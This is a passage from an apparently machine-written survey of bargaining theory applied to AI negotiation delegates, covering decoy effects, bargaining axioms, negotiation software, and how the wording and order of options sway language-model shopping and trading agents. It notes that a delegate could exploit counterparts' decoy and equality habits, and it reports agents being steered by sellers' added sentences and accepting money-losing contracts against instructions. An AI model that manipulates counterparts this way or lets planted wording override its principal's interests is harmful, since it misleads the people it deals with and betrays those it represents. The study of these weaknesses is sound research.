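Decoys worked better for the less unequal contract. Adding (30, 130) made (40, 120) the middle option, but the share of pairs choosing it stayed at 18%. When both original contracts were very unequal, at (50, 150) and (150, 50), adding (170, 30) did not significantly change how often pairs agreed on the middle one, (150, 50). A less plausible decoy, which demanded 155 points against 5, was as effective as the more moderate one.

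In *Essays on Social Reference Points and the Compromise Effect in Bargaining*, Maus (2024) looked for the same effect in a simpler setting. One person proposed a division of £20, and the other could accept it or leave both with nothing. The 110 participants took both roles. When the proposer could offer only £12/£8 or £16/£4, responders rejected the £16/£4 offer 57% of the time. Adding an £18/£2 option reduced this to 48%. When the fairer offer was £10/£10 instead of £12/£8, adding the £18/£2 option did not significantly change the rejection rate.

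More tolerance did not lead to more £16/£4 agreements, partly because some proposers switched to the greediest offer. The share of pairs that agreed on £16/£4 fell from 11% to 9%, and failures rose from 13% to 20%, though neither change was significant. The experiment is therefore evidence of an effect on what people will accept, but it doesn't reproduce the effect on final agreements that Galeotti and colleagues found.

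### Why the studies disagree about IIA

Navarro and Veszteg report that their data support independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), while Galeotti and colleagues reject it. Part of the difference is in what the participants saw. In Navarro and Veszteg's study, a tax on large shares changed the value of many ways to divide 150 hens, but no option was added or removed. Galeotti and colleagues added a third contract to a list of two, where it was easy to see. They leave open whether their effects would persist on much longer lists.

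The studies' results are also more consistent than their conclusions suggest. The farmers could always find a division that gave them roughly equal earnings, and many pairs wanted one. Galeotti and colleagues found little effect when the list included an attractive equal contract. Nydegger and Owen's test with the 60-cent limit also left the even split available. IIA may appear to hold in these cases because people have found an agreement they like without comparing it with the rest.

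The statistical tests differ too. Navarro and Veszteg mainly compared average earnings, which can hide a change in how often people choose a particular deal. In the second row of their table, equal-earnings deals fell from 64% to 52% of agreements with the tax, a drop about as large as the decoy effects, but average earnings did not change significantly. Galeotti and colleagues counted agreements on one contract and had to assume that bargainers choose equally often between tied contracts. Without that assumption, a move from 46% to 55% between two mirror-image contracts doesn't strictly violate IIA, because the axiom allows either one.

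It is safer for a delegate to assume that people's agreements are fairly stable when the sides bargain over a range of outcomes that includes an equal split, and easier to sway when someone presents a short list of options without one.

### Should a delegate copy these patterns?

If a delegate learns from its principal's past deals that the principal likes equal splits and middle options, it could reproduce both habits or correct them.

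The case for copying is that people paid real money for equality. A farmer who could have earned 120 without a deal, but took 100 so that both earned the same, gave up 20. If that was a considered choice, a delegate that refuses the deal is pursuing its own idea of success instead of its principal's. Copying can also make it easier to deal with people. In both experiments by Galeotti and colleagues, adding a third contract reduced the average time to agree by 8% to 13%. Adding (55, 45) to (40, 120) and (65, 55) also cut the share of talks that failed from 7% or 8% to less than 1%.

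The argument for correcting both habits is that they depend on things the counterpart can control. In the 1979 experiment, players with the larger prize gave up about a third of their tickets when both sides knew the prizes. A counterpart can prompt a similar comparison by revealing how little it earns. It can create a middle option even more easily, by adding a demand it never expects the other side to accept. Many companies already try to limit such influence when they hire. Galeotti and colleagues mention a common guideline that interviewers judge candidates against the requirements of the job, not against each other.

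A delegate can include a preference for equal payoffs in a contract's score, but not a preference for the middle option. Suppose each side's score is its own payoff minus half the gap between the two payoffs. The contract (40, 120) then scores 0 for side 1 and 80 for side 2, while (65, 55) scores 60 and 50. The Nash rule picks (65, 55) with these scores, although it would pick (40, 120) if the scores were just the payoffs. Adding (155, 5) doesn't change the scores of the first two contracts, and side 2 would refuse the new one because its score would be below zero. The delegate can therefore respect a preference for equality and still satisfy IIA. It couldn't reproduce the compromise effect this way, because the score of (65, 55) would have to rise when another contract was added.

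This also affects how to interpret the experiments on scale invariance. People didn't follow the axiom when the scores were their own earnings. But if a farmer cares about equal earnings, doubling that farmer's eggs changes the gap between the two farmers' earnings as well as the unit. The correct scores would have to include that concern, and the axiom might still hold for those scores.

In Maus, adding the £18/£2 option reduced rejections of £16/£4 from 40% to about 36% even when a computer chose the offer at random, so the offer couldn't reveal the other person's intentions. This is some evidence against the argument for copying that an extreme option carries information because it makes a moderate demand look reasonable. A counterpart's extreme demand may be evidence about what it wants, but it gives the principal no reason to value the middle contract more.

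So a delegate should correct the pull towards the middle and ask its principal about the pull towards equality. For example, it could ask someone selling a bicycle whether they would accept $20 less than another buyer had offered so that both sides gained equally. It should ask before the counterpart makes an offer and check whether the answer changes when the seller doesn't know what the buyer gains. Some principals will have no such preference. A purchasing department, for instance, might not care whether its supplier gains as much from a contract as it does.

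Even if the delegate corrects these habits on its own side, a human counterpart may still have them. The delegate should expect some people to refuse an unequal deal that would pay them more than no deal. If its principal's fallback justifies the inequality, the delegate should have evidence of that ready.

A delegate could also exploit these habits. In the first experiment by Galeotti and colleagues, adding the decoy (120, 40) to the options (40, 120) and (65, 55) raised side 1's average payoff from about 56 points to 61, counting failed talks as zero. Side 2's average fell by more, from about 62 to 55.

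## How negotiation software estimates preferences and options

In most laboratory experiments, researchers tell each participant what every deal would pay, but a delegate has to estimate this for its principal. Negotiation programs date back to the 1980s (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*). A conventional program has five parts, and each can introduce its own error.

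| Part | Typical error | Axiom that would limit the damage | What the axiom doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of issues and their possible values | Real deals are missing, or impossible ones are included | IIA | A missing deal that the rule would have picked |
| Utility function, which scores each deal for the principal | Wrong unit or wrong priorities | Scale invariance | Wrong priorities |
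| Reservation value, the principal's score for no deal | A fallback that is out of date | Continuity | Large errors |
| Model of the counterpart's scores | Tactics look like preferences | Scale invariance | A false order of priorities |
| Strategy for making and accepting offers | Demands depend on the best deal listed | IIA | Conceding faster than the counterpart |

These programs usually exchange complete deals that give a value for every issue, so they avoid the losses that come from settling issues separately.

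### Additive utility functions

Most of the programs below use an additive utility function, which scores each issue separately and adds up the results. Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, write the score of a deal ω with m issues as

u(ω) = w₁v₁(ω₁) + … + wₘvₘ(ωₘ)

Here ωᵢ is the deal's value on issue i, vᵢ scores that value, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose a seller gives price a weight of 0.8, delivery 0.15 and warranty 0.05, and scores each issue from 0 to 1. A deal with the best price, the worst delivery date and a middling warranty (0.5) scores 0.8 + 0 + 0.025 = 0.825.

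This form greatly reduces what the delegate has to learn. One test problem used by Tsimpoukis and colleagues has 7,203 possible deals, but about 30 numbers are enough to score them all.

But an additive function can't represent issues that affect each other. If a firm can use its workshop hours only when it also has the van, no single score for the van is correct, because the van's value depends on whether the firm also gets the hours. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations* (2025) studies such problems with a mediator that asks each side either to score a deal or to compare two deals. The mediator only needs to find a nearly efficient deal, so it doesn't have to learn either side's preferences completely.

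### Fitting scores to a ranking

People often find it easier to compare deals than to score them, so Tsimpoukis and colleagues start with the principal's favourite deal and a short ranking of complete deals. They then use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a total under linear constraints, to find additive scores that fit the ranking. The favourite deal must score 1, and each ranked deal should score at least as much as the next. If no scores fit the whole ranking, the method minimises the total size of the violations.

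They tested this on simulated neighbours trading electricity. With about 50 of the 7,203 deals ranked, the estimated scores put the deals in almost exactly the right order. The researchers also compared a program's target scores over 180 rounds with the targets it would have had using the true preferences. The differences added up to 0.12, compared with 2.56 for a simpler method that awards points by position in the ranking.

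Software can rank a principal's options correctly and still give them the wrong scores. The Nash rule's split depends on how risk-averse the principal is, which can't be inferred from a ranking of amounts of money.

Tsimpoukis and colleagues also suggest that any remaining violations would mean the principal had made a mistake in answering. As they formulate the problem, however, giving every deal a score of 1 satisfies every comparison, even if the answers contradict each other. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores of ranked deals would expose contradictions, but some of these would come from honest answers about issues that interact. The firm above might prefer hours with the van to hours alone, but prefer getting neither to getting the van alone. No additive function can satisfy both comparisons with a gap.

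A program can also rank a person's priorities correctly but give them the wrong weights. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald, 2021) describes a competition finalist called agentKT. It takes the principal's best deal, changes one issue at a time to its value in the worst deal, and asks where each altered deal belongs in the ranking. It uses the answers to order the issues by importance, then assigns fixed weights by position, which for three issues are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

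For the seller above, agentKT would treat the best price with the worst delivery and warranty as equal to the worst price with the best delivery and warranty, although the seller scores these deals at 0.8 and 0.2. Scale invariance doesn't help, because the error changes how the seller's own deals compare with each other. The delegate could find the error by asking the seller to choose between the two deals.

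### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes some of the principal's time and patience. Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, treat this as a cost c in the same units as the deal's score. Their delegate starts with a range of possible scores for each deal and an estimate of the chance that the counterpart would accept it. It then follows these steps:

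1. For each deal it hasn't asked about, it calculates an index z. This is the value at which a question about the deal would just pay for itself, so that the expected amount by which the deal's value exceeds z equals c. The deal's value takes into account that the counterpart may refuse.
2. It compares the highest index with the value of the best option it already knows, which at first is no deal.
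3. If the index is higher, it asks the principal to score that deal, pays the cost and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise it stops asking and proposes or accepts the best option it knows.

The method adapts the economist Martin Weitzman's 1979 solution to a problem about which closed boxes to open when opening each one costs money.

In Baarslag and Gerding's example, a delegate is buying software. No deal is worth 0.2, and each question costs 0.2.

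| Deal | Possible scores | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | Certain | 0.37 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.6 | Certain | 0.30 |
| C | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The delegate asks about A first because A might be excellent. If A scores more than 0.325, the delegate accepts it. Otherwise, it asks about C and proposes C. If every score in each range is equally likely, the principal averages about 0.35 after costs, compared with 0.325 from asking only about C.

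Baarslag and Gerding tested the method on 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. It did better than four simpler strategies when the penalty for asking a question was between 0.1 and 0.7. When the penalty was above about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and take the no-deal payoff of 0.25.

The method has two important restrictions. First, it treats the scores of different deals as unrelated, so learning that the principal dislikes late delivery in one deal doesn't help it score the others. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, instead describe the whole utility function with a limited set of unknown parameters, so one answer can inform the scores of many deals.

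The second is that the delegate may propose or accept only deals it has asked about. This prevents an unpleasant surprise, but it has a large downside in the software example, where accepting B without asking would give the principal 0.5 on average and never less than 0.4.

*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) drops that second restriction. Its delegate finds the best sequence of offers given what it knows now, then the best sequence given each possible answer to a question. The question's value is the average improvement across those answers, and the delegate asks only if this outweighs the burden of asking.

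Suppose a safe deal is worth 0.7 and a riskier one is worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The delegate plans to offer the riskier deal first because its average is 0.75. It could first ask its user whether the riskier deal is worth more than 0.75. A "yes" wouldn't change the plan, but a "no" would lower the average to 0.625, so the delegate would offer the safe deal first. If the counterpart has an 80% chance of accepting each deal, asking raises the expected value by 0.024. If the safe deal were worth 0.6, neither answer would change the order, so asking would add nothing.

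A delegate whose bargaining rule satisfies IIA can skip questions about deals that have no chance of being chosen. A delegate using the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule may have to ask about the principal's best deal even if that deal won't be chosen, because the rule measures the principal's gains against it.

In tests on three standard scenarios with 258 possible questions, Baarslag and Kaisers's method beat strategies that chose questions to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. It also did significantly better than asking nothing when the penalty for each question was less than 6% of the highest possible score. The simulated principals always answered truthfully, which real people answering questions in a chat may not do.

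### Estimating the counterpart and making concessions

The delegate can't ask the counterpart the same questions and expect honest answers, so agentKT counts what the counterpart proposes. In an example about catering for a party, the counterpart asks for sandwiches 22 times, sushi 3 times and other foods 21 times. The program gives sandwiches a score of 1. It scores sushi by dividing the 3 sushi requests by the 24 requests for everything except sandwiches, which gives about 0.13.

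This formula fails when the counterpart has proposed only two foods. If it asks for sandwiches 45 times and sushi once, both score 1. A counterpart can also mislead the program by repeating a demand it doesn't care about and later trading that demand for something valuable.

Most competition programs concede according to the time left. In the version that Tsimpoukis and colleagues use, a program that starts by demanding its best deal has a target of

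r + (b − r)(1 − t^(1/e))

where r is the lowest score it will accept, b is its best score, t is the fraction of the time that has passed, and e sets how fast it concedes. Suppose r is 0.4 and b is 1. Halfway through, a program with e = 0.2 still demands 0.98, while one with e = 5 accepts 0.48.

This formula can commit a delegate to a bargaining rule that its developer never chose. Suppose two delegates use the same value of e, concede down to their no-deal payoffs, and can find any deal that meets both targets. They agree as soon as such a deal exists. At that moment, each delegate's target is the same fraction of the way from its no-deal payoff to its payoff from its own best deal, so the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement.

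The delegates therefore violate IIA, so a counterpart can gain by hiding the deals that are best for the delegate's principal.

The delegate must also estimate the counterpart's reservation value. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language-model agents do this in 1,800 simulated price negotiations each. The leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how accurately they judged the counterpart and how much they gained.

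To find out where an agent loses money, Zhang and colleagues compare its normal results with its results when given the best estimate the evidence allows, and when given the truth. They also calculate the best possible strategy. Suppose an agent earns 30 by itself, 33 with the estimate and 35 with the truth, while the best strategy earns 50. Better information would gain it only 5 of the missing 20, so its main problem would be how it bargains.

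### What the competition measures

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has compared negotiation programs every year since 2010. Until 2019, its main league gave each program its principal's full utility function. That year, the league introduced uncertain preferences by giving each program only a ranking of some of the possible deals, then scored the agreements with the true function.

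Aydoğan and colleagues report two rankings of the 21 entrants, one by each program's own average score and one by the average product of both sides' scores. AgentGG came first on its own score (0.76) but fifth on the product. The program winkyAgent came first on the product (0.56) but seventh on its own score.

Neither ranking measures distance from the Nash agreement. The product comes closer, but it matches the Nash rule's product of gains only if both no-deal payoffs are zero.

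In the 2020 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, each program received a partial ranking of possible deals, including its best and worst, and a reservation deal that set its payoff if the talks failed (ANAC, 2020). Programs could ask for more comparisons during the negotiation. The program with the highest average individual score won.

Each question reduced the final score by 0.1 unless the organisers set a different penalty. agentKT was designed to ask one question per issue and then three more. With five issues and the default penalty, those eight questions would take 0.8 off a maximum score of 1, so the design makes sense only when the penalty is much smaller.

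A tournament average also depends on which opponents enter, and it doesn't show which axioms a program satisfies. The organisers could test this by repeating some negotiations after removing deals that weren't chosen the first time.

### The list of possible deals

All these methods for estimating preferences assume that the delegate already knows every possible deal. The ordinal protocol studied by Hazon and colleagues makes the same assumption, although it needs no scores. Aydoğan and colleagues list both "domain learning" and preference elicitation among the field's open challenges.

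Leaving out a whole issue is more serious than leaving out one deal. If the list of issues omits the warranty, the delegate can't propose any deal that includes one. The omission is easy to miss because the weights for price and delivery still add up to 1.

De Clippel and Eliaz's model of disclosure relaxes the assumption that both bargainers know the same options. Each bargainer knows of one option that the other doesn't, but only one, and the model doesn't cover how a bargainer might discover more.

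*Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (2014) offers a partial remedy. The software keeps an incomplete ranking of deals and returns a shortlist. The principal can then apply preferences that nobody entered in advance, and may also notice if none of the deals includes a warranty.

The competition's Diplomacy league shows how hard the problem becomes when programs can't calculate what a deal is worth. Diplomacy is a board game in which players form alliances and support each other's moves. In the first round in 2019, none of the five programs entered beat a version that didn't negotiate. In the second round, the most successful program simply asked other players to support moves it already planned to make.

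A delegate can ask its principal whether anything is missing from the list, but Baarslag and Kaisers's formula can't calculate the value of this question because it requires a list of the possible answers, and the answer might be an issue the delegate has never considered.

### Building the Nash rule into a learned agent

A program that learns from human negotiations also learns the poor compromises in them. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, try to correct this by building the Nash rule into a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them in small steps. The model outputs a score for each side. During roughly the last quarter to two fifths of the process, a correction at each step pushes the scores towards larger gains for both sides and penalises scores below the no-deal payoffs or outside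 the feasible set.

The table shows the average product of the gains as a percentage of the product at the Nash agreement. The two human datasets contain negotiations over camping supplies and over books, hats and balls.

| Method | Simulated problems | Camping supplies | Books, hats and balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24% | 6% | 67% |
| One correction at the end | 51% | 6% | 66% |
| Correction at every step | 59% | 46% | 88% |
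| Correction in the final steps | 99% | 54% | 89% |

With the correction in the final steps, every proposal also gave both sides at least their recorded no-deal payoffs.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method assumes the feasible set is always a quarter circle with radius 1. In the simulated problems, the no-deal payoffs are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.4. If the two sides' no-deal payoffs are independent, a program that ignored its inputs and always proposed about 0.71 for each side would always give both sides more than their no-deal payoffs. It would also reach about 99% of the highest possible average product of the two sides' gains over no deal.

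For the two human datasets, the corrected model's results imply a Nash product of 0.5, the value for a quarter circle when both no-deal payoffs are zero. If Singh and colleagues calculated the benchmark this way, the same fixed proposal would score 100%. A better test would use feasible sets of different shapes and check whether the proposals change as the Nash rule requires. Someone would still have to find an actual contract that gives the two sides the proposed scores.

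The method requires both sides' no-deal payoffs and priorities as inputs, a limitation that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Even a program that applied the Nash rule perfectly would depend on these inputs. On the quarter circle, the rule gives each side 0.71 if both no-deal payoffs are zero. If the counterpart falsely claims a no-deal payoff of 0.4, side 1's score falls to 0.58. If side 1 could get 0.6 elsewhere but its delegate has recorded zero, that agreement is worse for side 1 than no deal. The program would still report that the agreement gave each side at least its no-deal payoff.

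In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) check a language model's messages without changing the model. Their software compares each message with the rules of the bargaining procedure and can repair it before the counterpart receives it. In 30 trials per condition with each of two models, a structured procedure raised the share of successful negotiations from about 97% to 100% for one model and from 93% to 100% for the other. Adding the checks made the outcomes less variable.

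They also ran an auction in which each bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in every trial, but the other did in only 3%. A message checker can stop a delegate from accepting less than its recorded reservation value, but it can't verify that the value is right.

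## How language-model delegates respond to framing

A conventional negotiation program works from numbers that someone has entered. A language model also reads the words around the numbers, so a seller can influence its choice without changing any payoff. Researchers have measured this mostly in shopping tasks, where the model picks a product without bargaining. These tasks are simpler than negotiation, but they show how much wording can shift the scores a delegate brings to it.

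### What a seller's sentence is worth

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this influence in terms of price. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but added a sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The increase at that point is the sentence's *price-equivalent*. The audit covered 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines.

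The table shows some of the headphone results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that served as the reference.

| Sentence added | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (The other product had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

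Six of the sentences tested won at least 95% of the time at equal price, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. A test that only counts wins would rate them about equally strong. It would also rank the stock warning above the sentence about buyers keeping the product, even though GPT-4o switched away from the product with the stock warning for a much smaller saving.

### New information and reworded facts

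Most of these sentences carry information. If 10,000 customers really chose a product, that is some reason to prefer it, so a model that responds to the claim doesn't violate any bargaining axiom. The danger is misreporting, because the model can't tell whether the claim is true. GPT-4o took relevance into account. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from "coffee experts" was worth 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for one from "audio experts".

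Three of the comparisons gave both products the same fact in different words:

- "25% of shoppers" against "1 in 4 shoppers" had a price-equivalent of zero.
- A rating of 4.8 out of 5 against 9.6 out of 10 also came out at zero.
- Nine in ten buyers keeping the product, against one in ten returning it, came out at 22.3%.

The rating comparison is close to a test of scale invariance, since it doubles the unit without changing the underlying fact. GPT-4o passed with a score of zero, but a model that always chose the first product would also score zero, because each wording appeared first in half the trials.

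Scale invariance doesn't cover the third comparison. Replacing the number of buyers who keep the product, k, with the number who return it, 10 − k, reverses the scale, and the axiom only allows multiplication by a positive number. The change is more like the one in Nalebuff's negotiation, where one company counted gains and the other counted sacrifices. Both numbers still describe the same outcome, so a consistent delegate would ignore the change.

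On a $130 pair of headphones, 22.3% is about $29. If this wording made a buyer's delegate overvalue the headphones by that amount, the Nash rule would split the imaginary gain evenly, and the buyer would pay about $14.50 too much. This estimate is rough because Buecheler and colleagues caution that a price-equivalent is not a willingness to pay.

The effect also varies a lot between models. The "keep it" wording offset a price increase of 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and 1.6% for GPT-4o mini, but had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Amazon's Nova Micro preferred it even at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time when their prices differed by 10%, so it seems to have given little weight to price.

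Each category had only six pairs of products, and rephrasing the task changed the strongest results by up to about 8 points. Most of the models are also old by late 2026, so the figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a current delegate. Buecheler and colleagues separately tested Jev, a newer model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The "keep it" wording had no effect on Jev, but the effect of the best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when they supplied the product details as structured data instead of prose.

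### When a preference becomes an absolute priority

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models on a simulated shopping website. In each trial, the model had two product pages open and had to put one of the products in the cart. The table shows by how many percentage points each feature raised a product's chance of being chosen. The features included added sentences, such as expert recommendations, best-seller claims and special offers.

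| | Added sentence | Added sentence, prices and ratings matched | Higher rating | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 53 | 62 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 56 | 47 | −9 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 62 | 34 | −10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 | 0 | 3 | 89 |
| 30 people | 10 | | 5 | 4 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that models are much more susceptible than people. The evidence for this is clearest for ratings. For added sentences, the comparison depends on the model and on whether one uses the results for matched or unmatched products. People saw only the unmatched products. On those, GPT-5 shifted by 13 points, close to the 10 points for people, and six other OpenAI models in the study shifted less than people did.

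The models also reacted to small differences in price or rating almost as strongly as to large ones. User profiles had a similar all-or-nothing effect. When the profile described a user on a tight budget, the model mostly chose the cheaper product and largely disregarded everything else.

Framing matters for preference scores. The seller from the previous section gives price a weight of 0.8 and delivery 0.15. A deal with the best price and the worst delivery scores 0.8, while one with a price score of 0.98 and the best delivery scores 0.934. A delegate told that "price matters most" will choose the lower-scoring deal if it treats price as an absolute priority. Scale invariance can't correct this mistake, just as it can't correct agentKT's fixed weights.

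### Order comes before the axioms

A bargaining rule takes a feasible set as its input, and a set has no order. If a delegate's choice depends on which option is listed first, the delegate is not following a bargaining rule as the theory defines it, and testers can't interpret its results on the other axioms until they control for order.

Order effects are common and hard to predict. In the price audit, GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence had little effect. On the shopping website, with prices and ratings matched, the same model was about 40 percentage points less likely to choose the product it viewed first. A result from one display is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option about 97% of the time in the audit, so Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons between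 models.

Longer lists give the platform more influence. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half of the listings 77% of the time in ACES, a benchmark for shopping agents. In Magentic Marketplace, another study Affonso cites, agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that replying quickly gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. A delegate with this habit would close a deal before learning its alternatives, so it would also misjudge its disagreement point.

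### Decoys and shortlists

A decoy needs at least three options, and both sets of main experiments offered two. They therefore say almost nothing about IIA.

Affonso cites studies that found decoy effects in language models similar to the 20–30% shifts that decoys cause in people's choices. In the paper's own market simulation, however, Affonso assumes the shopping agent's biases. Six sellers and a platform learn by trial and error to profit from them, and consumers lose 37% of their surplus. The loss is 29% when the agent is biased only towards certain positions, and about zero when it has only the decoy bias. This suggests that a platform facing such an agent would gain more by selling the top position than by planting decoys. The simulation can't show that real models resist decoys, because the result depends on how strong Affonso assumed each bias to be.

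A delegate can also create an unintended decoy effect in its principal. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant that ranks products correctly and shows the buyer the best two. The buyer gives extra weight to price or quality, whichever stands out.

Suppose a shop sells product A, worth $100 to the buyer and priced at $42, and product C, worth $40 and priced at $20. A's quality stands out, so the buyer takes it and gains $58. Now suppose A's price drops to $40, and an assistant finds product B, worth $85 and priced at $30, and shows it beside A. A is still the better deal, with a gain of $60 against $55. But A costs a third more than B and is only 18% better, so its price stands out. If the buyer then gives quality half its usual weight, A scores 50 − 40 = 10 and B scores 42.5 − 30 = 12.5. The buyer takes B and ends up $3 worse off than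 before, even though A became cheaper and the assistant ranked everything correctly.

Guo and colleagues assume that a delegate buying on its own chooses without distortion, so in their model it avoids this loss. The shopping experiments give good reason to doubt that assumption. If the principal wants to approve the deal, the delegate could present one recommendation and show the runner-up only if asked.

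### Project Deal and Project Swap

Language models have also traded real goods. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each. After an opening interview with each employee, Claude models bought and sold the employees' belongings without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, which the employees then carried out.

Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time for comparison. In two of the four copies, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

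The people represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. So a principal looking at a finished deal probably can't tell whether the delegate bargained badly. The difference showed only in a comparison of two sales of the same item, and axiom tests rely on the same kind of comparison.

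Some of the delegates' mistakes came from the interviews, which lasted less than ten minutes. One employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. It had worked out what he liked, but nobody had told it that a second one would be worth much less to him.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much a delegate can learn from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to trade and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information, not because they traded badly.

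No bargaining axiom can correct a ranking that gets 18 of 45 pairs of deals wrong. Scale invariance and IIA both assume that the delegate can correctly identify which of two deals its principal prefers.

### Supply contracts between language models

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both got zero. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available profit, though they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

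The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse such offers. Such contracts violate individual rationality. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. Software could catch these errors by calculating each side's profit before the model accepts, without using bargaining theory.

When the same model played both sides, the buyer got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These figures don't test symmetry, because the buyer had information that the seller lacked.

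When Liang and Xu replaced written messages with numerical offers alone, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%. The payoffs hadn't changed, so a bargaining rule would have given the same division. Some of the shift may be legitimate, though, since a message can also reveal information about the buyer's demand.

Patience had the largest influence on the division. Each model's instructions gave a discount factor for both sides, where 0.9 means that a deal one round later is worth 90% as much. The discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the design could explain. The models were right to respond to them, since a patient bargainer should get more under the standard theory of alternating offers. But the principal chooses the discount factor, and a round between language models takes seconds, so the number need not reflect what the principal loses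 by waiting. Both models took the stated values as given, whereas a real counterpart would have to decide whether to believe them, as it does with a claim about an outside offer.

### Do instructions matter?

Trading experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much a delegate's instructions matter. In Project Deal, telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on what it sold, what it charged or what it paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of the gap disappeared once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices those sellers had given in their interviews. In Project Swap, as in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Yet Liang and Xu cite a competition with 182,812 negotiations, run by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which prompt strategy was one of the main influences on the results.

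The content of the instruction may explain much of this. "Negotiate hard" describes how to bargain but doesn't change the options, scores or fallback, while an asking price or a discount factor changes the description that the delegate bargains from. A principal who wants a better deal should probably use the interview to specify those numbers rather than a tone.

### When the principal edits the offers

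Many principals will not want to hand over the whole negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each of three games. An Advisor proposed offers for the player to accept or change, a Coach commented on the player's own offers, and a Delegate acted alone. All three used the same model. Players preferred the Advisor (44%) to the Delegate (19%), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains.

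Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to players editing the AI's proposals. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own in every condition, but when players could change or ignore those proposals, they moved back towards the trades people make unaided. The Delegate's proposals also raised unassisted players' gains by 21.6%.

The axioms therefore apply to the delegate and its principal together. A delegate could satisfy IIA and still produce agreements that violate it, if its principal sees a decoy and asks for the middle option. Testers should include the principal's approval step whenever the real service has one.

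### A test for each axiom

Direct tests of scale invariance, IIA or monotonicity in bargaining between language models seem to be rare, if any exist. Liang and Xu came close in their supply-chain study, where they doubled the retail price from 60 to 120 in 720 negotiations but left the production cost at 30. That change more than triples the available profit and raises the best order for a high-demand buyer from 80 units to about 87, so a different division of the profit would not be evidence against scale invariance.

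Doubling the cost as well would double every profit without changing the best order. The test would still be weak, because both sides' units would change by the same factor and the egalitarian rule would pass. The tester has to change one side's unit but not the other's.

The examples from earlier sections can supply the paired problems. Payoffs are given for side 1 first.

| Property | First description | Second description | Expected result |
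|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance, unit | 100 units, one point each for both sides | Two points per unit for side 1 | Same split in units |
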